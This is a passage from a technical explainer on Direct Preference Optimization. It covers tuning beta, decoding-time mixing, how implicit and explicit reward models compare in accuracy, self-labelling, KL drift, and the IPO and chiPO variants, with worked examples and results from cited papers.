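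### Trying other values without retraining

Searching for a good β takes a lot of compute. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model in *GAW-PO* takes about 40 GPU-hours, so testing four values of β with three learning rates each would take about 480. With decoding-time realignment, a mixing rule from Liu and colleagues, researchers can explore many values of β from a single run.

The rule follows from the definition of the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$. Raising the ratio of the two models to the power w gives

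$$\pi_{ref}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{w} = \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta/w}\right)$$

When rescaled to sum to 1, the right-hand side is the best policy for the reward $\hat r_\theta$ with a KL coefficient of β/w. The margin on every pair is multiplied by w.

This holds even if training stopped early, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. But a new run at β/w might learn a different implicit reward, especially if the run is short or the labels are noisy. The mixture shows the effect of changing the penalty while keeping the reward already learned.

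Mixing next-token scores only approximates this policy, because the software has to choose each token before it knows the rest of the response. Suppose there are three possible responses, "A X", "A Y" and "B", with these probabilities:

| Response | Reference model | Trained policy | Exact mixture, w = 2 | Token by token, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A X | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| A Y | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
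| B | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The token-by-token version chooses A slightly too rarely. It scores the first token by how often the trained policy chooses A, and that policy still follows A with Y a fifth of the time. The score doesn't reflect that the mixture will make this mistake less often. The error is small in this example, but it can build up over a long response.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a promising β on validation prompts and then retraining at that value, which avoids running two models in deployment. Weights between 0 and 1 are safer than large ones because they interpolate between two models that both write coherent text. It therefore makes sense to train once at the lowest stable β and use the mixture to explore higher values.

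### A tuning procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure for standard DPO with AdamW:

1. Check whether the software sums or averages the log-probabilities. A β copied from a recipe with the other convention can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.
2. Compare a sample of the labels with those of a more reliable judge. If the agreement is close to chance, fix the labels before tuning anything. A high β only limits the damage.
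3. Try values such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with the same two or three learning rates for each. Under plain SGD, the learning rates should instead be inversely proportional to β.
4. Save checkpoints throughout each run and record the KL divergence. A low β may do best halfway through a run and worst at the end, and a high β may simply need more steps.
5. Choose by the quality of generated responses on held-out prompts, since DPO losses at different betas aren't comparable. Include a test of something the starting model already does well, such as factual questions, and keep the final benchmark out of the selection.
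6. If the best β is at the edge of the range, extend the range. The mixture of the trained and reference models is a cheap way to see whether a higher β is worth a new run.
7. Consider a separate β for each pair only if the labels clearly differ in reliability. Compare it with the tuned fixed β and with the same values shuffled at random among the pairs.

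## How good is the implicit reward as a reward model?

β-DPO sets β from the gaps between implicit rewards, and decoding-time realignment treats the implicit reward as the quantity to maximise. Both depend on how well β log(π/π_ref) ranks responses outside the training data. The obvious comparison is with the separate reward model that RLHF would train on the same pairs, which researchers call an explicit reward model. It starts from the same language model and uses the same loss, but has a linear head: it multiplies the hidden state after the last token (a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers that encodes the text so far) by a vector of trained weights. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

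β has almost no effect on accuracy. Once training is over, changing β multiplies every score by the same positive number, which can't change the order of two responses. The β used in training could still matter, but Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found little difference. They trained Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback at β = 0.03 and β = 0.1, with six combinations of learning rate and training length. Held-out accuracy never differed by more than 1.3 points between the two values, and neither was consistently ahead.

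### What the score of a single token means

The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the implicit reward is too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the individual terms mean. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Let V be the value of a state, the highest penalised score that any policy can expect from that point on, and let $r_t$ be the reward for token t. For the best policy,

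$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t|x,y_{<t})} = r_t + V(\text{state after } y_t) - V(\text{state before } y_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which PPO estimates with its value model and DPO computes from two log-probabilities. Adding up the terms cancels every intermediate value and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt is β log Z(x). The "Q" in the title is the Q-function, the expected future reward after choosing a particular token. Multiplying the model's logits (its raw next-token scores) by β gives this function, up to a constant at each position.

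The three responses "A X", "A Y" and "B" from the decoding example show how this works. Their probabilities are what one gets at β = 1 if "A X" has a reward of 1.39, paid at the end, and the others have a reward of 0:

| Token | Reference model | Trained policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| X after A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Y after A | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |

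"A Y" and "B" are equally bad, with a total of −0.56 each. But the token scores show that the mistake in "A Y" was choosing Y. Choosing A was good because it made "A X" possible.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this credit assignment in a real model. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The token scores changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is a coloured figure and some further examples in an appendix, with no measure of how often it works.

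Searching for responses with a high likelihood under the DPO model is, in theory, the same as searching for a high reward. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. Keeping more made the summaries very long and lowered the win rate, so the likelihood score seems unreliable for unusual text.

The derivation assumes an exactly optimal policy and ends in the ordinary DPO loss, so training still constrains only the totals. Suppose the data only compare "A X" with "B". A policy that chooses A 80% of the time and then picks X or Y at random has the same margin, 1.39, and the same loss as the policy in the table. Yet it gives X no credit and ranks "A Y" well above "B". Preference data that covered every response would rule this policy out, but real datasets cover very few.

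Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, calling the token scores "weakly identified". They tested it on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in the steps of a solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, a DPO-trained reward had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 27.8. They then trained the average log-ratio of every partial solution to predict whether the finished solution would be correct, and the score rose to 39.1. Accuracy at picking a good complete solution rose much less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. The log-ratio can evidently carry information about individual steps, but training on comparisons of whole responses is a poor way to put it there. The token scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest scores at earlier checkpoints and at the final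 one.

### Accuracy on new kinds of data

For whole responses, Lin and colleagues ran the basic comparison. They trained both kinds of reward on three models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and three datasets (Anthropic's dialogues, votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and UltraFeedback), with three seeds each. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the accuracies were:

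| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit reward | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The implicit and explicit rewards performed about equally well on data similar to their training data. On the other datasets, the explicit reward did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 points on average and at most 7. But both rewards lost over 10 points on those datasets, so the change of data lowered performance much more than the choice of reward did.

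Other datasets differ in both prompts and responses, but separate tests with Gemma 2B changed only one at a time. The explicit reward also did better in these tests, both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when the responses changed to text from a Llama 3 model. However, after training on Arena votes, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was about a point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 56.3% for the explicit reward.

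### Why a paraphrase can fool the implicit reward

The gap is odd because the two rewards share a model, a dataset and a loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the final layer. To simplify the mathematics, we can assume that training changes only this layer and leaves the hidden states fixed.

For an explicit reward, the final layer is the linear head. Write h(y) for the hidden state at the end of response y. A small training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response, y′, in proportion to

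$$h(y')\cdot\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

The score of a response y′ rises if its hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response should rise even if the two share no words.

For an implicit reward, the final layer is a matrix with a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The change in the score is now a sum over every pairing of a position k in y′ with a position l in a training response y. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient:

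$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[y'_k = y_l] - \pi(y'_k\,|\,c_l) - \pi(y_l\,|\,c'_k) + \sum_v \pi(v|c_l)\,\pi(v|c'_k)$$

Here $c_l$ and $c'_k$ are the texts before the two positions, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Pairings with the preferred response count positively and those with the rejected one negatively. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match but can be negative if they differ. It is likely to be negative when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

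Take a question with four possible one-word answers, and one training step on a pair in which people preferred "Yes" to "No":

| Answer | Initial probability | Change in log-probability (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The step changes the rows for "Yes" and "No". The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" change only because the probabilities must sum to 1, and they change by the same amount, so the step doesn't affect which of the two is ranked higher. An explicit reward would raise "Sure" and lower "Nope" if the hidden states group the words by meaning.

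Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden states and one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens outside the training data stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. They also prove that, under the same conditions, the explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best linear separator of the training data would rank correctly.

They then dropped these restrictions and trained whole models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four handwritten responses expressing agreement were preferred, and four expressing disagreement were rejected. Both rewards ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, while the implicit reward fell to about 2%, averaged over four small models. That is far below chance and means the implicit reward ranked almost every pair backwards. Negative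 coefficients can produce this reversal. However, a model can fit only eight responses by learning their exact wording, so this is close to a worst case.

### The results on real preference data

The same group compared the rewards on real datasets, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
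| | Same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH results fit the theory best. The implicit reward was nearly perfect on its own dataset but close to chance on maths problems from another source, while the explicit reward was no less accurate on those problems than on the original dataset.

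The chat results are less clear. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward on reworded responses, but it was also less accurate on the original ones, and rewording lowered its accuracy by 4 points, compared with 9 for the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues reply that even held-out pairs from the same dataset use new wording, so the token-level weakness should appear there too. That's plausible, but Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on held-out pairs, and their implicit rewards scored between 75% and 82% on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues had tuned the learning rate, training length and β for accuracy on that dataset, and most of their models were larger, so I would guess that some of the 11-point gap reflects training settings or model size.

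Nobody has a good explanation for the implicit reward's 10-point win on maths and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues predicted only that the explicit reward would lose its special advantage when the subject changes, and they leave the cases where the implicit reward wins to future work. The win may not be a general pattern. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the implicit reward from Lin's Gemma 2B beat the explicit reward after training on Arena votes (74% against 62%) but lost to it after training on UltraFeedback (72% against 83%).

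### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues show that a network can learn to recognise good responses without becoming able to generate them. This counts against the popular explanation that the implicit reward has a harder job because the same network must do both, and generating is often harder. For the implicit reward to score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in $10^{30}$ attempts, the trained policy can recognise correct answers perfectly and still generate them less than once in $10^{25}$ attempts.

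They checked this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, Pythia 1B's implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, slightly above the explicit reward's 98.0%, yet the same model generated no valid routes. In further experiments, the gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained the explicit reward on the hidden states of every token instead of only the last.

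Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a different cause, that the implicit reward is too flexible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,500 numbers, its final layer has 125 million weights, while the linear head of an explicit reward model has 2,500. When they flipped preference labels at random, only the implicit reward could memorise them. Under their theory, a larger family of models has a looser upper limit on its error, but its actual error need not be larger. The linear head also sits on top of a network with billions of weights, which could presumably memorise the labels too with enough training. The experiment still fits the token-level account well, since a separate row of weights for every token makes it easy to memorise particular wordings.

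Their study is also a partial replication. They trained both rewards from the same Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, with labels from a larger reward model, so that the true preference probabilities were known. The explicit reward was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses. It also matched the true probabilities more closely, but this result is harder to interpret because their formula for the implicit probabilities in that comparison leaves out β. If they computed the probabilities that way after training with a β below 1, the predictions would be too confident even if the ranking were perfect.

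Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found that the published Tülu 3 reward model outperformed the published Tülu 3 DPO model, although both were built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base. Each item in their benchmark has four responses in different styles and a prompt that suits only one of them. The reward model was right in 62.7% of pairwise comparisons and the DPO model in 55.4%. When picking the best of all four responses, where guessing gives 25%, the reward model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%. This comparison is less controlled because the two models may differ in their training data as well as in the type of reward.

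### When a DPO model labels its own data

In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each new prompt, a reward function scores them, and the policy trains on pairs made from the best and worst responses. If the policy's own implicit reward is good enough to score the responses, there is no need to train another model or collect more labels.

In theory, though, the policy has nothing new to learn from itself. Call the DPO-trained policy $\pi_0$ and use it as the reference model for a second round with the same β. Suppose that the labels follow the probabilities implied by its implicit reward. At the exact optimum, the new margin on every pair equals the old one, which gives

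$$\pi_1(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} = \pi_{ref}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

This is the decoding-time mixture with a weight of 2, so the second round has the same effect as halving β. It exaggerates whatever the first round learned, including its mistakes. In practice, developers record only which response wins each comparison, which treats a predicted preference of 55% as a certainty and exaggerates the ranking further.

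Lin and colleagues measured the practical cost. They trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, then ran two more rounds on new prompts with eight responses each. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Labels from | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

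Self-labelling gained 1 point, while the explicit reward gained almost 4 from the same original preference data. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar difference without generating new text. They used a reward to replace the all-or-nothing labels in the original dataset with probabilities, then ran DPO on these. The policy was better when the probabilities came from an explicit reward than from an implicit one.

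An explicit reward is only a good labeller if its own training data are decent. Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels and compared ordinary DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO. Their win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses, were:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Iterative DPO with explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 72.7% |
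| 30% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, the explicit reward had learned little of value, and each round made the policy worse.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) keeps self-labelling but gives it a small role. Its implicit rewards agreed only modestly with GPT-5.2's judgements of which of the policy's own responses were better, so the method adds them to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight of just 0.03. The rewards are all zero at the start of training, so they contribute nothing then. At the later checkpoints the paper reports, their gradient is less than a fifth the size of the DPO gradient, so training still depends mainly on the original preference labels.

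## Does beta keep the trained model close to the reference model?

β keeps the trained model only loosely close to the reference model. In most experiments a larger β leaves the trained policy closer to the reference model, except at very small values, where plain SGD barely moves the policy. But the DPO loss does not limit that distance at any value of β. If the labels on a pair are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and it may not change at all when the policy moves probability to responses outside the dataset.

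### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues consider a pair of responses where people always prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first response over the second by exp(gap/β), which is infinite for every β, so the second response gets a probability of zero. Setting β = 100 to stay near the reference model therefore gives the same optimal policy as setting β = 0.01.

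Small samples of labels are often unanimous even though few real preferences are. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first response and that three people label the pair. The chance that all three choose the first response is 0.8³, or 51%. So about half the time the labels are unanimous, and the DPO optimum gives zero probability to a response that a fifth of people would have chosen.

Many datasets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the policy that minimises the DPO loss on such data doesn't depend on the reference model at all, for any positive β. (Strictly speaking, the loss has no minimum here. It approaches zero as the margin goes to infinity.)

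β still matters in practice because real training stops early, and the updates on a pair fade at a smaller margin when β is larger. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's remaining influence to implicit constraints of this kind, including early stopping, weight decay and the limited capacity of the network.

### Why an underfitted reward model protects RLHF

RLHF would have the same problem if its reward model fitted unanimous labels perfectly. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits these labels and its reward gaps stay finite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference model. If the reward model gives a gap of 3 for a pair with unanimous labels, the best policy changes the odds by a factor of $e^{30}$ at β = 0.1 but only about 20 at β = 1, so β still controls how far the policy moves.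 DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though early stopping can partly make up for this.

The label-flipping experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai fits this argument, since only the implicit reward could memorise the random labels.

If the rewards are bounded, so is the KL divergence. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that if every reward lies between −R and R, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

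$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Suppose rewards lie between −R and R. The best policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its average reward can be at most 2R higher than the reference model's, so its penalty, β times the KL, can't exceed 2R. With R = 3 and β = 0.1, this limits the KL to 60 nats, which is a loose limit. DPO has no equivalent limit because its implicit rewards are log-ratios, which are unbounded.

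### IPO: a target for the margin

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the logit function. They show that, under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a response beats another one. The logit has no upper limit. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to it, while raising p from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises p itself:

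$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\succ\mu)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that a person prefers y to a random response from μ, and τ has the role of β. This is the RLHF objective with a different reward, so the formula for the best policy still applies. The margin between two responses at the optimum is

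$$\Delta = \frac{p(y_1\succ\mu) - p(y_2\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 1/τ.

IPO doesn't have to estimate these probabilities. It fits the margin to the labels by squared error, counting every pair in both orders. With the preferred response first, the margin is Δ and its target is 1/τ. With the rejected response first, the margin is −Δ and its target is 0. The two errors add up to

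$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + (-\Delta)^2 = 2\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}$$

The last term is constant, so up to a constant factor the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{IPO} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. If the margin exceeds 5, the gradient moves it back toward the target, whereas DPO would keep increasing it.

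The table returns to the pair with three labels and a true preference of 80%. It gives the margin at the optimum for each possible outcome, with β = τ = 0.1:

| Labels for the better response | Probability | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | infinite | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 38.4% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 of 3 | 9.6% | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.8% | minus infinity | −5 |
| Exact share known (80%) | – | 13.9 | 3 |

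The IPO margins average exactly 3 nats, the margin for the true share, so sampling errors in the labels cancel out over many such pairs. But with DPO, a single sample of unanimous labels gives an infinite margin.

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison per pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The reference policy was uniform. After 18,000 steps, the policy trained with DPO always chose A, at every value of the regularisation strength τ they tried. The policy trained with IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. Solving IPO's least-squares problem gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

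A drawback of IPO is that all pairs get the same target when each pair has one label, even if one preferred response is far better than the rejected response and another is only slightly better. The policy can learn the difference only from responses that appear in several comparisons, or by generalising between similar pairs.

### Responses outside the data

IPO limits the margin on labelled pairs, which is not the same as limiting the KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a small example of the gap. (Direct alignment algorithms are methods that, like DPO, train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.) A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. Nobody has compared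 $y_3$ with anything. The total DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is lowest at Δ = 0. If the reference model is uniform, every policy that makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely reaches this minimum. One such policy has probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). Another has (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε) for any small positive ε, and in the limit this becomes (0, 0, 1), which puts all the probability on the unseen response. β can't distinguish between these policies because it multiplies a margin of zero.

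With a uniform reference model, the KL here can't exceed log 3, or 1.1 nats. If the reference model instead gave $y_3$ a probability of $e^{-50}$, moving all the probability to $y_3$ would produce a KL of 50 nats, and the loss still wouldn't change.

Each preference pair in a real dataset constrains only one difference between log-probabilities, so many policies fit the data equally well. The network and the optimiser determine which one training reaches. Training starts from the reference model and takes small steps, and a network treats similar texts similarly, so training doesn't necessarily reach the extreme solutions.

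Some drift does occur, at least in a toy setting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose among 27 possible sequences of three actions. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference pair using DPO, IPO or SLiC, a variant of DPO with the loss max(0, 1 − βΔ). With all three methods, the trained network put substantial probability on sequences outside the data, and the trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The spread of probability also differed between repeated DPO runs at β = 0.1. A single pair is an extreme case, but it shows that the loss does not prevent a real network from drifting.

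### Coverage

Reinforcement learning theory uses the term coverage for how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might produce. Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that there is a constant C such that, for every policy π under consideration,

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} \le C \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

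They prove that DPO can't guarantee a good policy without this condition, even if the implicit reward is nearly exact on everything the reference model produces. Suppose the reference model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$, β = 0.1, and both implicit rewards are 0.01 too low. Each response is then exp(−0.1), or 0.905, times as likely as it should be. The missing 9.5% of the probability must go to $y_3$, which the reference model never produces, so the KL is infinite. A real language model would give $y_3$ a tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability were $e^{-200}$, the error would add about 19 nats to the KL.

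The proof establishes that such a policy can fit the data well, not that training will find it. Song and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about what happens in practice. They add a KL penalty to the DPO loss and measure it on responses that the policy generates during training, as PPO does. The responses need no labels. They call the method Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) and compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts:

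| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 69 means that the DPO model typically gave each token in its summaries at least 3.7 times the probability that the reference model did. Policies trained with the explicit penalty stayed closer to the reference model and wrote better summaries.

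Song and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. But HyPO has to generate text during training.

Another remedy is to label fresh responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes an online version of IPO, in which a preference model compares pairs of responses from the current policy, including any unseen responses the policy has drifted towards.

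### χPO: a stronger penalty without new data

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) keep the training offline but change the penalty. They argue that the KL divergence is too weak because it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, so a response that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes only 6.9 to the average. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself, up to constants, so the same response contributes 1,000.

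Their method, χPO, penalises the sum of the two divergences. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty replaces the logarithm in the loss with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

and the loss on a pair becomes −log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l)), with a cap on the size of the difference. If rewards vary by at most 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to exp(10), or 22,000, times as likely as the reference model does. Under the combined penalty, the limit is 1 + 1/β, or 11 times.

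An example from the paper shows why the limit helps. The reference model gives response A half the time and response D almost all the rest. Responses B and C each appear once in 20,000 times. A has a reward of 0.5 and D has a reward of 0. One of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but the developer doesn't know which. There is a 14% chance that a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains neither B nor C, and then the learner can only guess which of the two is better. If it guesses wrong, a model trained with DPO at β = 0.05 gives the wrong one 69% of the time. A model trained with χPO at the same β gives it 0.05% of the time and almost always gives A.

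However, DPO at β = 0.1 would choose A 98% of the time, so a better β fixes the problem in this example. The claim that no β can fix it depends on a more complicated construction in the paper's appendix.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for χPO. Apart from constants, one of which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, the trained policy falls short of any other policy π by at most about

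$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi}{n}}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

where n is the number of pairs, provided β suits the policy in question. For a policy that always chooses A, $C_\pi$ is 2, so 10,000 pairs give a bound of 0.014. For a policy that always chooses B, $C_\pi$ is 20,000 and the bound is 1.4, which is useless because rewards never exceed 1. χPO can therefore match what the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly.

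The χPO loss alone doesn't remove the ambiguity about unseen responses. In the example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, it is also lowest whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely, whatever the probability of $y_3$. The guarantee also assumes that implicit reward gaps stay within a fixed range for all responses, including unseen ones, but the loss measures these gaps only on labelled pairs.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds:

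| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

After one pass over the data at β = 0.05, an ordinary setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does much better when training lasts too long or β is too low. Part of this advantage comes from comparing them at the same β, which imposes a stronger penalty in χPO. The results support χPO as a safer choice for someone who can't tune β carefully, but they don't show that it beats well-tuned DPO.

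### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers first measured over-optimisation carefully in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

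$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving away from the reference model sooner, much like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Even a penalty measured on the policy's own responses can therefore leave the policy optimizing a faulty reward, though it stays closer to the reference model.

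Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with a low β did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL continued to rise. The decline began too early for the usual explanation, that the model has seen the same examples too many times. DPO and SLiC showed a similar rise and fall when the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

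β clearly affected the final KL divergence in these runs, but it controls the distance from the reference model only indirectly. A value that gives a safe distance for one model or training length may not do so for another. At the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models and over-optimised almost immediately.

The formula from RLHF also fitted the DPO win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows more than they support this particular formula. Each win rate also comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points.

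IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or none. It also reached lower KL divergences at the same β, but β has a different meaning in IPO than in DPO. The IPO loss in this study has a target margin of 1/β, so its β corresponds to 2τ, while DPO has no fixed target. The shape of the win-rate curve is therefore better evidence for IPO than the lower KL. SLiC's updates on a pair also stop at a margin of 1/β, yet it over-optimised about as much as DPO, so unlimited margins on labelled pairs can't be the whole explanation. IPO differs from SLiC in that it pulls margins back when they exceed the target.

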